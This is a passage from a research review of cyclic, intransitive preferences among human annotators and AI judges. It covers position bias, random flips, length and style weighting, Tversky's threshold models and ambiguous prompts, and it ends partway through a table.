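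Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed checking whether an annotator's choices are transitive instead of repeating questions, which takes time and tires people. When ties aren't allowed, even an annotator who guesses is transitive 75% of the time, so Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for forced choices. The measure also assumes one fixed criterion, but an annotator who judges one pair on grammar and another on fluency can produce a cycle without being unreliable.

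AI judges are more consistent than the ten annotators, but they still sometimes change their verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran identical judgements ten times each at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at a rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, and 5.3% on AlpacaEval. The rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, so the instability was concentrated in a minority of close calls. Across the four judges, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

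Ayyagari did not isolate the cause of the flips, but suspects that cloud services introduce small rounding differences when they process requests in batches, and that these can change a close decision. Both benchmarks compare each response with a fixed reference, so the experiment contains no triads and no cycles. If a 5% flip rate is the chance that two runs disagree, the halving rule gives cycles in about 2.5% of triads. The true figure is probably lower, because a flip in a close comparison will usually just swap two neighbours in the ranking, which does not create a cycle.

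### How position bias makes cycles

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two OpenAI judges 29 tasks, 50 times each. It distinguishes inconsistency between runs from a lasting preference for whichever response is shown first, because repeating a judgement does not reveal an error that the judge makes every time.

Suppose three responses are equally good and a judge picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. The share of triads that are cyclic then depends on the order in which each pair is shown. If A comes first against B, B comes first against C and C comes first against A, each response has the advantage once, and 37% of triads are cyclic. If A comes first against both others and B comes first against C, the bias favours the ranking A, B, C, and only 21% are cyclic. If the order is random for each comparison, the average is 25%, the same as if the judge guessed at random.

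A judge that always picks the first response forms a cycle every time with the rotating layout and never with the fixed one. A developer who always lists responses in the same order could therefore find that a judge is perfectly transitive even though it ignored the responses' content.

Position bias also distorts the comparison between the two directions of a cycle. If each pair is always shown in the same order, the bias shifts each of the three choices toward one direction or the other, and three equal shifts can't cancel. One direction will therefore be more common even if the judge otherwise follows Bradley–Terry exactly.

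Xu and colleagues ran every comparison twice in each order, so they could also see where order mattered. They called a pair consistent if the judge favoured the same response in both orders, and a prompt consistent if all three of its pairs were. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, order changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo did better, but on the most closely matched trio only 217 of 805 prompts were consistent.

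GPT-4-Turbo's preferences on that trio formed a cycle for one of the 217 consistent prompts (0.5%) and 22 of the other 588 (3.7%). Counting violations that involve ties, the totals were 1 and 67.

The split can't establish that position bias caused the 22 cycles. Suppose the judge's log-odds of preferring a response equal its lead in quality, plus a bias when it comes first or minus the same bias when it comes second. Swapping the order then changes the verdict only if the bias is larger than the lead. The order-affected prompts are therefore also the ones with close responses, where other kinds of error are most likely to change the verdict. Xu and colleagues also averaged the two orders before counting cycles, which cancelled much of the bias.

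Xu and colleagues ran a fairer test that kept the responses the same and either averaged over both orders or picked one order at random. Averaging reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction on the closest trio. Order therefore contributes to the violations, but more than half of them remained in every trio. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly raised violations because so many of its averages fell inside the tie band.

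The effect also appeared in the 20 models' overall win rates. These had no cycles with averaging, but when Xu and colleagues instead used a single call in a random order, one cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Over 50 such runs, the average departure from Bradley–Terry was about a third larger than with averaging.

Developers can also treat a change of verdict as a tie. When GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its answer with the order, Bansal and colleagues recorded the pair as a tie, and they left ties out of reward model training. This removes some cycles but also some training data. Ties made up 47.1% of that judge's comparisons.

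### Position bias in newer judges

Newer judges differ widely in how much order affects them. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three of them on pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs, picking whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on just one. GPT-4o-mini gave 329 order-dependent verdicts, 273 of them for the second summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 and favored the second position much less, with 68 for the second summary and 38 for the first.

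Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the most consistent judge in Ayyagari's experiment, changing 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard. The tasks and instructions were different, so its position bias there may have been smaller. Still, a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable while choosing by position, and a developer who only reruns the same prompts would not detect this.

Presentation order matters most when the judge is unsure. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Swapping the order of the two options changed 36.6% of JEV's verdicts at the lowest confidence and none at the highest. In a full round robin, 639 of 82,160 triads (0.8%) were cyclic.

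Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found a much larger effect on questions without an agreed answer. They presented pairs of short stories, each about someone violating a moral principle, and asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama 4 which violation was worse. Each set of stories covered seven principles, and each model judged six sets in two orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the model's choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In 8 of the 30, it changed whether the choices formed a ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

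In one of Grok's sets, the reversal nearly inverted the ranking. The violation Grok had ranked worst dropped to second from last, and the bottom three moved to the top. A judge that mostly picks by position would behave like this if the layout listed the principles in a fixed sequence. Both rankings were transitive, so counting cycles would not have revealed the problem.

### What changes to the instructions did

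Xu and colleagues tried to reduce violations on their closest trio by changing the instructions for their judge, GPT-4-Turbo. In some versions, the judge received a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had already written about the prompt. In others, it had to write out its reasoning before choosing, or could declare a tie.

| Instructions | Prompts unaffected by order (of 805) | Violations, with tie band | Violations, without tie band |
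|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Written reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist made almost no difference. Written reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order, yet the number of cycles doubled, which is hard to reconcile with position bias being the main cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out standards the judge applies unevenly across pairs. Reasoning may also add noise, because a small change early in the text can lead to a different conclusion. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

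Allowing ties raised the number of violations further, though some violations involving ties are not cycles. The prompts where order had no effect are better evidence of cycles, because every pair there has a clear winner. One of 217 such prompts produced a cycle with direct choices, and ten of 181 did with reasoning, a checklist and ties. Neither position nor a single random answer can explain those ten, since each verdict held in both orders.

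When Liu and colleagues varied the judge's instructions, accuracy and cycles rose together. Two of their four versions share the same criteria and differ mainly in a closing passage, so the comparison between them is nearly controlled. The decisive version tells the judge to find a clear winner whenever possible, and the cautious version tells it to declare a tie whenever in doubt. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the decisive version had 82.0% accuracy and cycles on 5.7% of prompts, compared with 76.8% and 2.3% for the cautious version.

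Liu and colleagues explain that a decisive judge makes more choices, which adds both correct preferences and random errors. But the rise in accuracy depends on how they scored ties. They describe accuracy as the share of all comparisons in which the right response won, so a tie counts as incorrect.

For example, suppose a decisive judge gets 85 of 100 comparisons right. A cautious judge calls 15 of them ties, 10 of which it would have got right and 5 wrong. Its accuracy is 75% if ties count as misses, but 88% if they are left out. Liu and colleagues say elsewhere that accuracy excludes ties, but caution would then normally raise accuracy rather than lower it, so the scores probably count ties as misses. If so, the trade-off is weak evidence about whether decisive instructions make a judge better at telling which response is better.

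### Is most of it random error?

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles in AI feedback come mainly from random error, and they build a method for cleaning training data on that basis. They assume this in their noise model rather than demonstrating it. In the model, the responses have a true ranking and each judgement independently reflects it with some fixed probability above one half, so only random error can produce a cycle.

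Their simulations start from the same premises. Of the simulated judgements that their method removed, 85% were errors, compared with 20% of all judgements. This shows that the method works if the model is right. They also take one training result as support. Reversing a random judgement in each loop produced a model that scored 51.0 on Arena-Hard, slightly below the 51.6 from deleting one. Both scores varied by about a point between runs, so the difference is weak evidence.

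Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for errors that may be more common on hard prompts, or for trade-offs between qualities such as accuracy and creativity, which can produce real cycles. They accept that their method may delete valid preferences where such trade-offs dominate.

They also contrast random errors with systematic ones, such as always preferring the longer answer, which they say don't disturb the ranking. That is true of a bias toward length, because responses can be ranked by length, but not of a bias toward position, because the same response can come first in one comparison and second in the next.

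Repeating identical judgements would test the claim, but Liu and colleagues report no such repeats for their cycle rates. They found cycles in 5% of sets of four responses for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Ignoring ties, independent error rates of 1.7% and 2.9% would produce that many cycles. Ayyagari's results suggest that random error could be large enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a judge in both studies, changed 5–10% of its verdicts between Ayyagari's runs on Arena-Hard. Random error that changed that many verdicts would produce cycles in roughly 7% to 14% of sets if it affected all pairs equally, and in fewer if it fell on close calls.

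Random error can't account for most of a judge's mistakes. Qwen3-32B's best accuracy was 85.7%. If the other 14.3% were independent errors, about a third of the sets would contain a cycle, and nearly a fifth would even if half of those errors were really ties. The observed rate was 6.7%. Most of the judge's wrong answers must therefore fit a ranking different from the benchmark's, so checking for cycles won't reveal them.

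Random error can produce cycles that are concentrated in a few documents, because some documents will have several summaries of nearly equal quality, and a judge will make more random errors on those. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* nevertheless concludes from this concentration that its cycles are not random noise. In its worst document, 17 of 56 triads were cyclic. A judge that guessed on every pair would average 14, with a standard deviation of about 3, so even there the judge appears to have been guessing.

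Studies that don't depend on single answers provide better evidence against the idea that random error alone causes cycles. Wasson and colleagues read each model's probabilities directly, so their results didn't depend on which answer was sampled. In 24 of their 60 sets, no ranking matched the more likely choice on every pair. This rate isn't comparable with those for triads, since a set of seven has many more chances to contain a cycle. Some of the probabilities were also close to 50%. Each set used a single presentation order, so position bias may have caused some of these cycles.

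Some recent judges also vary little when asked the same question again. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked GPT-6 Luna which of two European parties was further to the right, and 74% of its probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B. A judge with probabilities this extreme will nearly always repeat its answers, so if they form a cycle, asking again will usually produce the same cycle. Chawla and colleagues held both the wording and the order fixed, and independent noise around a single ranking still could not explain the choices of the models they tested.

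## Length, style and substance

Annotators and AI judges often favour longer or better-formatted responses. This preference can cause a cycle only if the weight they give to length or style, relative to quality, changes from one pair of responses to the next.

### A constant bonus for length

Suppose a judge scores each of three responses to the same prompt as its quality in points plus a fixed bonus for every 100 words.

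| Response | Quality | Words | Score with a bonus of 0.5 | Score with a bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 | 3.5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 200 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 300 | 2.5 | 7 |

The small bonus leaves the ranking at A, B, C and the large one reverses it. No size of bonus produces a cycle, because quality plus a bonus is still one number per response. This is true of any bonus or penalty that depends only on the response, such as extra points for bullet points or a penalty for a flattering tone. The bonus can also differ between prompts without producing a cycle, since all three responses in a triad answer the same prompt.

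A constant bonus for length can still change how many cycles appear. With a bonus of one point per 100 words, all three responses score 4, and a judge who picks at random between tied responses forms a cycle 25% of the time. When two responses are close in quality, the bonus may separate their scores and make cycles rarer.

A length bonus can also produce a cycle when a judge's preferences already have a cyclic part. One judge in an earlier example had log-odds of 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C, so its preferences had a large cyclic part but no cycle. Now suppose that B is 100 words longer than A, C is 100 words longer than B, and the judge starts to add 0.3 to the log-odds in favor of the longer response for every 100 extra words. The log-odds become 0.7, 0.7 and −0.2, which is a cycle. The cyclic part is the same size as before, but the bonus has weakened the overall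 ranking that had kept it from producing a cycle.

This limits what style control can do about cycles. Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' responses, publishes a leaderboard that adjusts for style, and Xu and colleagues drew on its September 2024 version in choosing their 20 models. The simplest adjustment of this type adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + β × (length(A) − length(B)))

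The researcher estimates β from the votes and then ranks by r alone, which can move a long-winded model down the ranking. But the length differences around any loop add up to zero, so no value of β can explain any of the cyclic part. An adjustment that gives 300 extra words barely more weight than 100 could fit some loops, because its terms need not cancel.

### When small differences in quality don't count

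*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a simple rule that does produce cycles. In a version of this rule for the three responses above, the judge picks the better response if their quality differs by two points or more, and otherwise the longer one. B then beats A because it is longer and only one point worse. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because it is two points better.

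This rule, which psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder, can be sensible. In Tversky's example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates differ by three IQ points or less, the employer picks the more experienced one. An annotator who isn't sure that one response is slightly more accurate than another might likewise choose based on formatting.

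A judge can produce a cycle even if it considers both quality and length in every comparison. Suppose each point of quality counts for 1, but each extra word counts for less as the length gap grows, so 100 extra words are worth 1.2 and 200 are worth only 1.5. Response B is 100 words longer than A and one point lower in quality, and C differs from B in the same way. B beats A by 1.2 to 1, and C beats B by the same margin, but A beats C by 2 to 1.5.

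Tversky put both cases into one formula, the additive difference model. The judge compares the responses one feature at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. For quality q and length l, A beats B if

f(q(A) − q(B)) + g(l(A) − l(B)) > 0

where f and g rise with the difference, and swapping the two responses only changes the sign. If both functions are straight lines, the formula reduces to one score per response. Tversky proved that with two features, transitivity holds in general only if f and g have the same shape apart from a change of scale. With three or more, every function has to be a straight line. That is a demanding condition for a judge who weighs accuracy, length and tone. The theorem guarantees only that some possible set of responses would form a cycle, however, and a given dataset may not contain one.

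Tversky expected the way options are presented to affect how people choose between them. People who see the options one at a time are more likely to form an overall impression of each, which leads to transitive choices, while people who compare them feature by feature are more likely to follow the additive difference model. In later experiments, people's choices were much more transitive when the display helped them combine the features of each option.

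Pairwise annotation shows two responses side by side, and guidelines that have annotators judge accuracy, then formatting, then tone encourage them to compare feature by feature. Such comparison might also help explain why GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contained more cycles when Xu and colleagues had it write out its reasoning, though added noise could too.

### Tversky's experiments

Tversky tested the threshold rule on choices between five gambles, from gamble a, with a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, to gamble e, with an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. The cards printed the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in the chance were hard to see.

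Tversky predicted that people would pick the gamble with the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours, and the one with the better chance of winning when they were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with unrelated gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices.

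The first participant, a student, chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and the violations were significant for five of them under Tversky's test. One participant described using almost exactly the threshold rule. Yet when Tversky explained transitivity, the participants were nearly certain that their choices had been transitive.

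The size of the steps mattered too. Tversky gave another 36 students a short version with three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern on the original set, six when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large, and eight when the steps in the prize were smaller.

A second experiment is closer to judging written responses. Students chose between college applicants described by percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. They were told that ability mattered most but that the scores might be unreliable. Of the 36 students, 15 tended to choose by ability only when the gap in ability was large. Tversky estimated this threshold for each of the 15 and created new applicant profiles around it.

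With three choices per pair, the students' majority choices formed cycles in 30.7% of triads. So few repeats leave a lot of noise. Tversky calculated that the best-fitting transitive preferences would have produced cycles in 19.9% of triads by chance, and that the threshold rule would have produced them in 30.2%. The evidence for the rule is therefore the difference of about 11 percentage points between the observed rate and the 19.9% expected by chance, among students chosen for their tendency to follow the rule.

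### How often people are truly intransitive

Tversky set out to show that people's preferences could be predictably intransitive under the right conditions, and did not claim to measure how often they are. Later researchers questioned whether he had shown even that.

The first problem was an error in Tversky's significance test. Regenwetter and colleagues recount that Iverson and Falmagne found it in 1985, and that only one participant's violation was significant under the correct test. At least 110 later studies still cited Tversky as having shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice. More accurate methods have since found violations in three of the eight participants, according to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024).

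The second problem is that a person who switches between transitive rankings, like the adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place, can have majority choices that form a cycle. There is a limit to how strong that cycle can be, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a loop. If someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings, then

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

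A judge who follows the threshold rule without error scores 3. The adviser scores exactly 2. Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, for a score of 2.15. That is over the limit, but with only 20 choices per pair, the excess could easily be due to chance.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to all eight of Tversky's participants and found a significant violation for only one. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two new sets of gambles. One student significantly violated the limit on both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did on the set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences in people.

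Their test rejects transitivity only when the evidence against it is strong, and other methods find more violations. Ranyard and colleagues report on analyses using Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour one model over another. These analyses found strong evidence against a mixture of transitive rankings for three of Tversky's eight participants and about a quarter of the people in four replications.

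Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from noise. People tend to decide more slowly and make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, so mistakes tend to be slow. The method identifies a preference for A over B only if, for every possible time limit, the person chose A within the limit at least as often as B. It works for any form of random error that averages out to zero, provided that stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

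The researchers applied the method to two earlier experiments with gambles, which had 60 and 30 participants. It could infer every preference in only 21% of the potential cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these, an average of 19.24% in the first experiment and 13.83% in the second were intransitive, and rates for individuals ranged from 0% to 50%. The method's guarantee applies to a person's true distribution of response times, but the researchers had to estimate that distribution from a limited number of choices.

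In the most common cycles, people made several small trade-offs, then reversed them when they faced the combined trade-off. They might repeatedly give up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then give up a much better chance for a lot more money. Tversky's participants cycled in the opposite direction, but the structure was the same. A trade-off between length and quality would need this structure to produce a cycle.

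The strict threshold rule has less support than intransitivity in general. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any version of the rule. Ranyard and colleagues found that, for about 20% of their participants, a threshold model fitted significantly worse than a model in which people weigh every difference, but not in proportion to its size. If length does cause cycles in preference data, the judge may well be weighing differences in length out of proportion to their size rather than ignoring small differences in quality.

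### Winning on most criteria

Judges could also produce cycles by counting criteria, for example by comparing two responses on accuracy, formatting and tone and picking the one that is better on at least two of the three.

| Response | Accuracy | Formatting | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

A single annotator can produce a cycle by preferring whichever response wins on more criteria. Suppose A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and formatting, and C beats A on formatting and tone. These are the same rankings as Ana, Ben and Cleo's, but each now belongs to a criterion instead of an annotator. The cycle appears because counting wins ignores their size, so slightly neater formatting counts as much as avoiding a serious factual error. An annotator who scored each response on all three criteria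 and added the scores could not produce this cycle.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested this idea on 62 college students, who chose between three imaginary marriage partners, X, Y and Z. X was the most intelligent, followed by Y and then Z. Y was the best-looking, followed by Z and then X. Z was the richest, followed by X and then Y. The students compared the partners in pairs, each pair at a different time, and could not declare a tie.

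Seventeen of the 62 students (27%) made cyclic choices, and all 17 preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as the majority rule predicts. Guessing would have produced about 15 or 16 cycles, but split between the two directions, so the students weren't guessing. Most of them weren't counting criteria either, because the majority rule would have led everyone to the same cycle, and the other 45 made transitive choices.

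The 17 students may have been switching between criteria rather than counting them. Suppose each student made each choice using one criterion picked at random. X beats Y on two of the three criteria, so a student would choose X with probability 2/3, and the same holds for the other two choices in the loop. The chance of a cycle in the predicted direction is then 8/27, or 30%, and the chance of the reverse is 1/27, or 4%. Among 62 students that gives about 18 cycles in the predicted direction and 2 in the reverse, while May found 17 and none. Each student judged each pair only once, so the experiment can't distinguish a fixed majority rule from switching between criteria, and neither can preference data with one label per pair.

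Evidence from later studies is mixed. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around a paradox in probability, in which the first usually pays more than the second, the second usually pays more than the third, and the third usually pays more than the first. A person who prefers whichever lottery usually pays more applies a kind of majority rule to the possible outcomes. Cycles could be the most common pattern of choices, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered explanations based on noisy but transitive preferences.

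*Transitive Mate Preferences* returned to choices between romantic partners, this time with repeated choices between each pair. All four transitive models it tested explained the data better than the four models that allow intransitivity. Compared with Butler and Pogrebna's results, this suggests that counting criteria may produce many cycles when a researcher designs the options to win on two criteria out of three, but few otherwise, and nobody designs the responses in a preference dataset that way.

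### What studies of length and style bias measure

Most measurements of length and style bias are averages over many pairs, and an average can't show whether the weight of a feature changes between pairs. *Feedback Forensics*, a tool for analysing preference datasets, is a good example. It reports how often the preferred response is the longer one, and the average lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. It also has an AI annotator apply rules such as "prefer the response in list format" and checks how well each rule reproduces the original choices:

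strength = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs that the rule applies to, and accuracy is the share of those pairs on which it picks the same response as the original annotator. A rule about lists that applies to 40% of pairs and matches the annotator on 75% of them has a strength of 0.2. But suppose the annotator favours lists when the responses are equally correct and dislikes them otherwise. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the rule matches half of the choices and has a strength of 0, even though lists affected every choice.

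Average length is even less helpful. In a cycle, each response wins once and loses once, so the preferred and rejected responses have the same average length. The judge with the two-point threshold prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. The winners and losers both average 200 words, so anyone looking at those averages would conclude that length played no part.

The share of pairs in which the longer response wins reflects that judge's bias, but it doesn't show whether the judge's preferences form a cycle. That judge picks the longer response in two comparisons out of three. A judge who ranks the responses B, C, A does too, without forming a cycle.

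Jahan and colleagues examined which qualities predict human preferences between long answers. They scored the answers in a sample of 5,074 comparisons on nine qualities, then fitted a model that predicts the preferred answer from the differences between the scores. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights. Conciseness, fluency, factuality, specificity and the use of examples had moderate ones. Relevance and grammar had negative weights, which they attributed to the two answers seldom differing much on either.

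These weights don't isolate the effect of length, because word count is not among the nine qualities and more complete answers are often longer. The conciseness measure is based on the share of words that carry content, so a long answer can score well on it.

The model multiplies each difference by a fixed weight, so it gives every answer a single score and can't produce a cycle. But it predicted human preferences about as well as leading AI judges did, which suggests that fixed weights capture much of what can be predicted about people's choices. It doesn't show that the weights never change, because the comparisons the model gets wrong could easily include a small share of cyclic preferences. In addition, about 70% of the sample came from SHP-2, where cycles can't appear.

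Jahan and colleagues tested AI judges for a bias towards longer answers as well as for cycles. Finding both in the same judge would not show that one caused the other, because a constant bonus for length could produce the bias while random errors produced the cycles.

Xu and colleagues measured cycles in their models' unedited responses. Length, formatting and quality varied together in those responses, so any of the three could have caused a given cycle.

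### How strong the case is

Uneven weighting of length or style is a plausible cause of cycles, but there is no direct evidence that it produces them in preference data. The evidence that people's choices form cycles in this way comes from studies of choices between gambles, applicants or imaginary partners, mostly with options that researchers had designed to produce cycles. Researchers have also constructed cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings to study training, but these cycles don't show how a judge would have compared the responses.

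In the studies of AI judges whose rates are comparable, cycles made up at most about 6% of triads, which limits how many could be due to length, style and substance. Random error and position bias probably account for some of them.

The best candidates for cycles caused by a trade-off between length and quality are those that persist when the two responses are shown in the opposite order, such as the ten that Xu and colleagues found when GPT-4-Turbo reasoned with a checklist and could declare ties. A simple first test would be to compare response lengths in those ten cycles. If the trade-off caused them, the longer response should win the two comparisons where quality is close and lose the one where the quality gap is large.

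A proper test would vary length and quality independently. For each prompt, a researcher could write responses at three levels of quality, for example by including three, two or one of the facts that the user needs. Each would come in a 100-word, a 200-word and a 300-word version, with the extra words adding no information. This makes nine responses, and three of the possible triads are especially useful:

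| Triad | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Threshold rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length opposes quality | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | A cycle, if the threshold lies between the small and large gaps |
| Length is equal | 200 words | 200 words | 200 words | No cycle |
| Length agrees with quality | 300 words | 200 words | 100 words | No cycle |

Padding a response may make the judge think it is worse, so the researcher can't control perceived quality perfectly. The test still works if padding lowers a response's score by the same amount in every comparison, because a constant penalty, like a constant bonus, can't cause a cycle.

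More cycles in the first triad would not by themselves establish the cause. A judge that adds a constant bonus for length may find the three responses nearly equal when length offsets quality, and random error will then produce more cycles. The judge therefore has to compare each pair many times, in both orders. Under a constant bonus with Bradley–Terry noise, the two directions of the cycle should be equally common, and with enough repeats the majority choices should be transitive. Under the threshold rule, the majority should continue to favor the longer response in the two pairs with a small quality gap and the better response in the pair with a large one.

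If the three rates around that loop add up to clearly more than 2, the judge can't just be switching between transitive rankings either. The researcher could then widen and narrow the gaps in quality, as Tversky did with the gambles. Cycles should disappear when every gap is above the threshold, because quality then decides every comparison. They should also disappear when every gap is below it, because length then decides them all.

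An AI judge could easily complete the whole design. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and comparing each pair ten times in each order takes 720 judgements per prompt. People would need a smaller version using only the first two triads, which share their middle response and contain six pairs in total. At 20 comparisons per pair, this takes 120 judgements per prompt, spread over several sessions with other prompts mixed in.

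## Ambiguous prompts and unclear criteria

Prompts and labelling instructions often don't specify what would make one response better than another, so the judge has to choose a standard. A judge who applies the same standard to every pair still produces a ranking, but if the two responses being compared influence which standard the judge uses, the choices can form a cycle.

### One question, two readings

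Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, use "Is coffee good for you?" as an example of a question that lacks context. Here are three made-up responses:

- **A:** "Yes. It contains antioxidants and makes most people more alert."
- **B:** "Yes. It contains antioxidants and makes most people more alert, though caffeine can raise blood pressure."
- **C:** "That depends on your health. Coffee has antioxidants, but caffeine can raise blood pressure, so if yours is already high, ask a doctor how much you can safely drink."

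An annotator who imagines a healthy user ranks the responses A, B, C, because the warnings get in the way of the answer. If she imagines a user with high blood pressure, she ranks them C, B, A. Suppose she imagines the healthy user unless something in the responses makes her reconsider.

| Pair | What she notices | User she imagines | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B adds half a sentence | Healthy | A |
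| B or C | Both mention blood pressure, and B is more direct | Healthy | B |
| A or C | C gives a warning that A leaves out entirely | High blood pressure | C |

The annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and each choice is right for the user she imagined in that comparison. This cycle resembles those produced by the threshold rule, under which only large differences in quality count. But a developer could remove this cycle by adding one sentence about the user's health to the prompt.

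Some real responses have the mix of strengths needed to form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed such cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings. In one pattern, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty, so two criteria are enough to produce a cycle. The four resulting datasets contain 216 to 363 examples each, but none of the examples are pairwise choices that a judge actually made.

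### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some prompts are unclear, such as "What is a transformer?", which could be about electrical equipment or neural networks. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, allowing more than one label per query. Only 1.9% had several meanings, but 18% lacked information needed for an answer and 76% were open-ended. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute about a fifth of the annotator disagreements they examined to underspecified tasks. For example, when the prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the server and another printed a command prompt.

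The labelling criterion can be unclear even when the request isn't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. They describe differences between annotators, but a single annotator could also switch between these meanings. When comparing two replies to someone who has lost a job, the annotator may choose the more informative one if both are equally sympathetic, but the more sympathetic one if the other is cold.

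Instructions can also list several criteria without specifying how to weigh them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) gives the example of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" The first names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the second recommends a single option in at most 12 words. If the two criteria the first answer meets have weights of 0.35 each and the two the second meets have weights of 0.15 each, the first answer wins 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes the second answer win by the same margin.

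Finally, the judge may understand the request and the criteria but lack a fact about the user. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market stall. The best reply depends on whether the user has enough credit for it.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects an annotator's preference but never reaches the reward model. It includes the user the annotator imagined, the meaning they gave to "helpful" and their own identity. The dataset keeps only the prompt, the responses and the choice, so the coffee cycle would look the same as one caused by a mistake.

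In their model, the chance that A beats B is the share of hidden contexts in which A is better, with ties counting half. The contexts have the same probabilities whichever two responses the annotator sees. Suppose she imagines the healthy user with probability p in each comparison, independently of the responses. Since her two rankings are exact opposites,

P(cycle) = p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

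This is the same formula as for a judge who makes mistakes at a uniform rate, so the less common reading has the same effect as random error. With enough repeats, her majority choices would all follow the more common reading, and the cycle would disappear.

Three or more readings can produce a cycle in the majority choices, as the adviser's three buildings did. The rates around the loop still can't add up to more than 2, the limit for a mixture of rankings. In the coffee example, the reading depends on the pair, and the rates add up to 3. The model of Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore covers random switching between readings, but not switching that the responses trigger.

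Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested whether hidden context can be detected in preference data. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. With one type of model, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data, where the criterion was not given. The experiment shows that a missing criterion makes preferences harder to explain. It does not show that a missing criterion causes cycles, because each conversation had only two responses and a cycle needs at least three.

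### Adding facts about the user

Malaviya and colleagues tested the effect of giving judges the missing context. Language models wrote follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes", for 1,881 underspecified queries. The responses were written without this context, and judges compared them either with or without seeing it. Three people judged each comparison in a sample of 100 queries per pair of models, and five AI judges covered the full set.

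| Models compared | Agreement between people, without and with context | Agreement between AI judges, without and with context |
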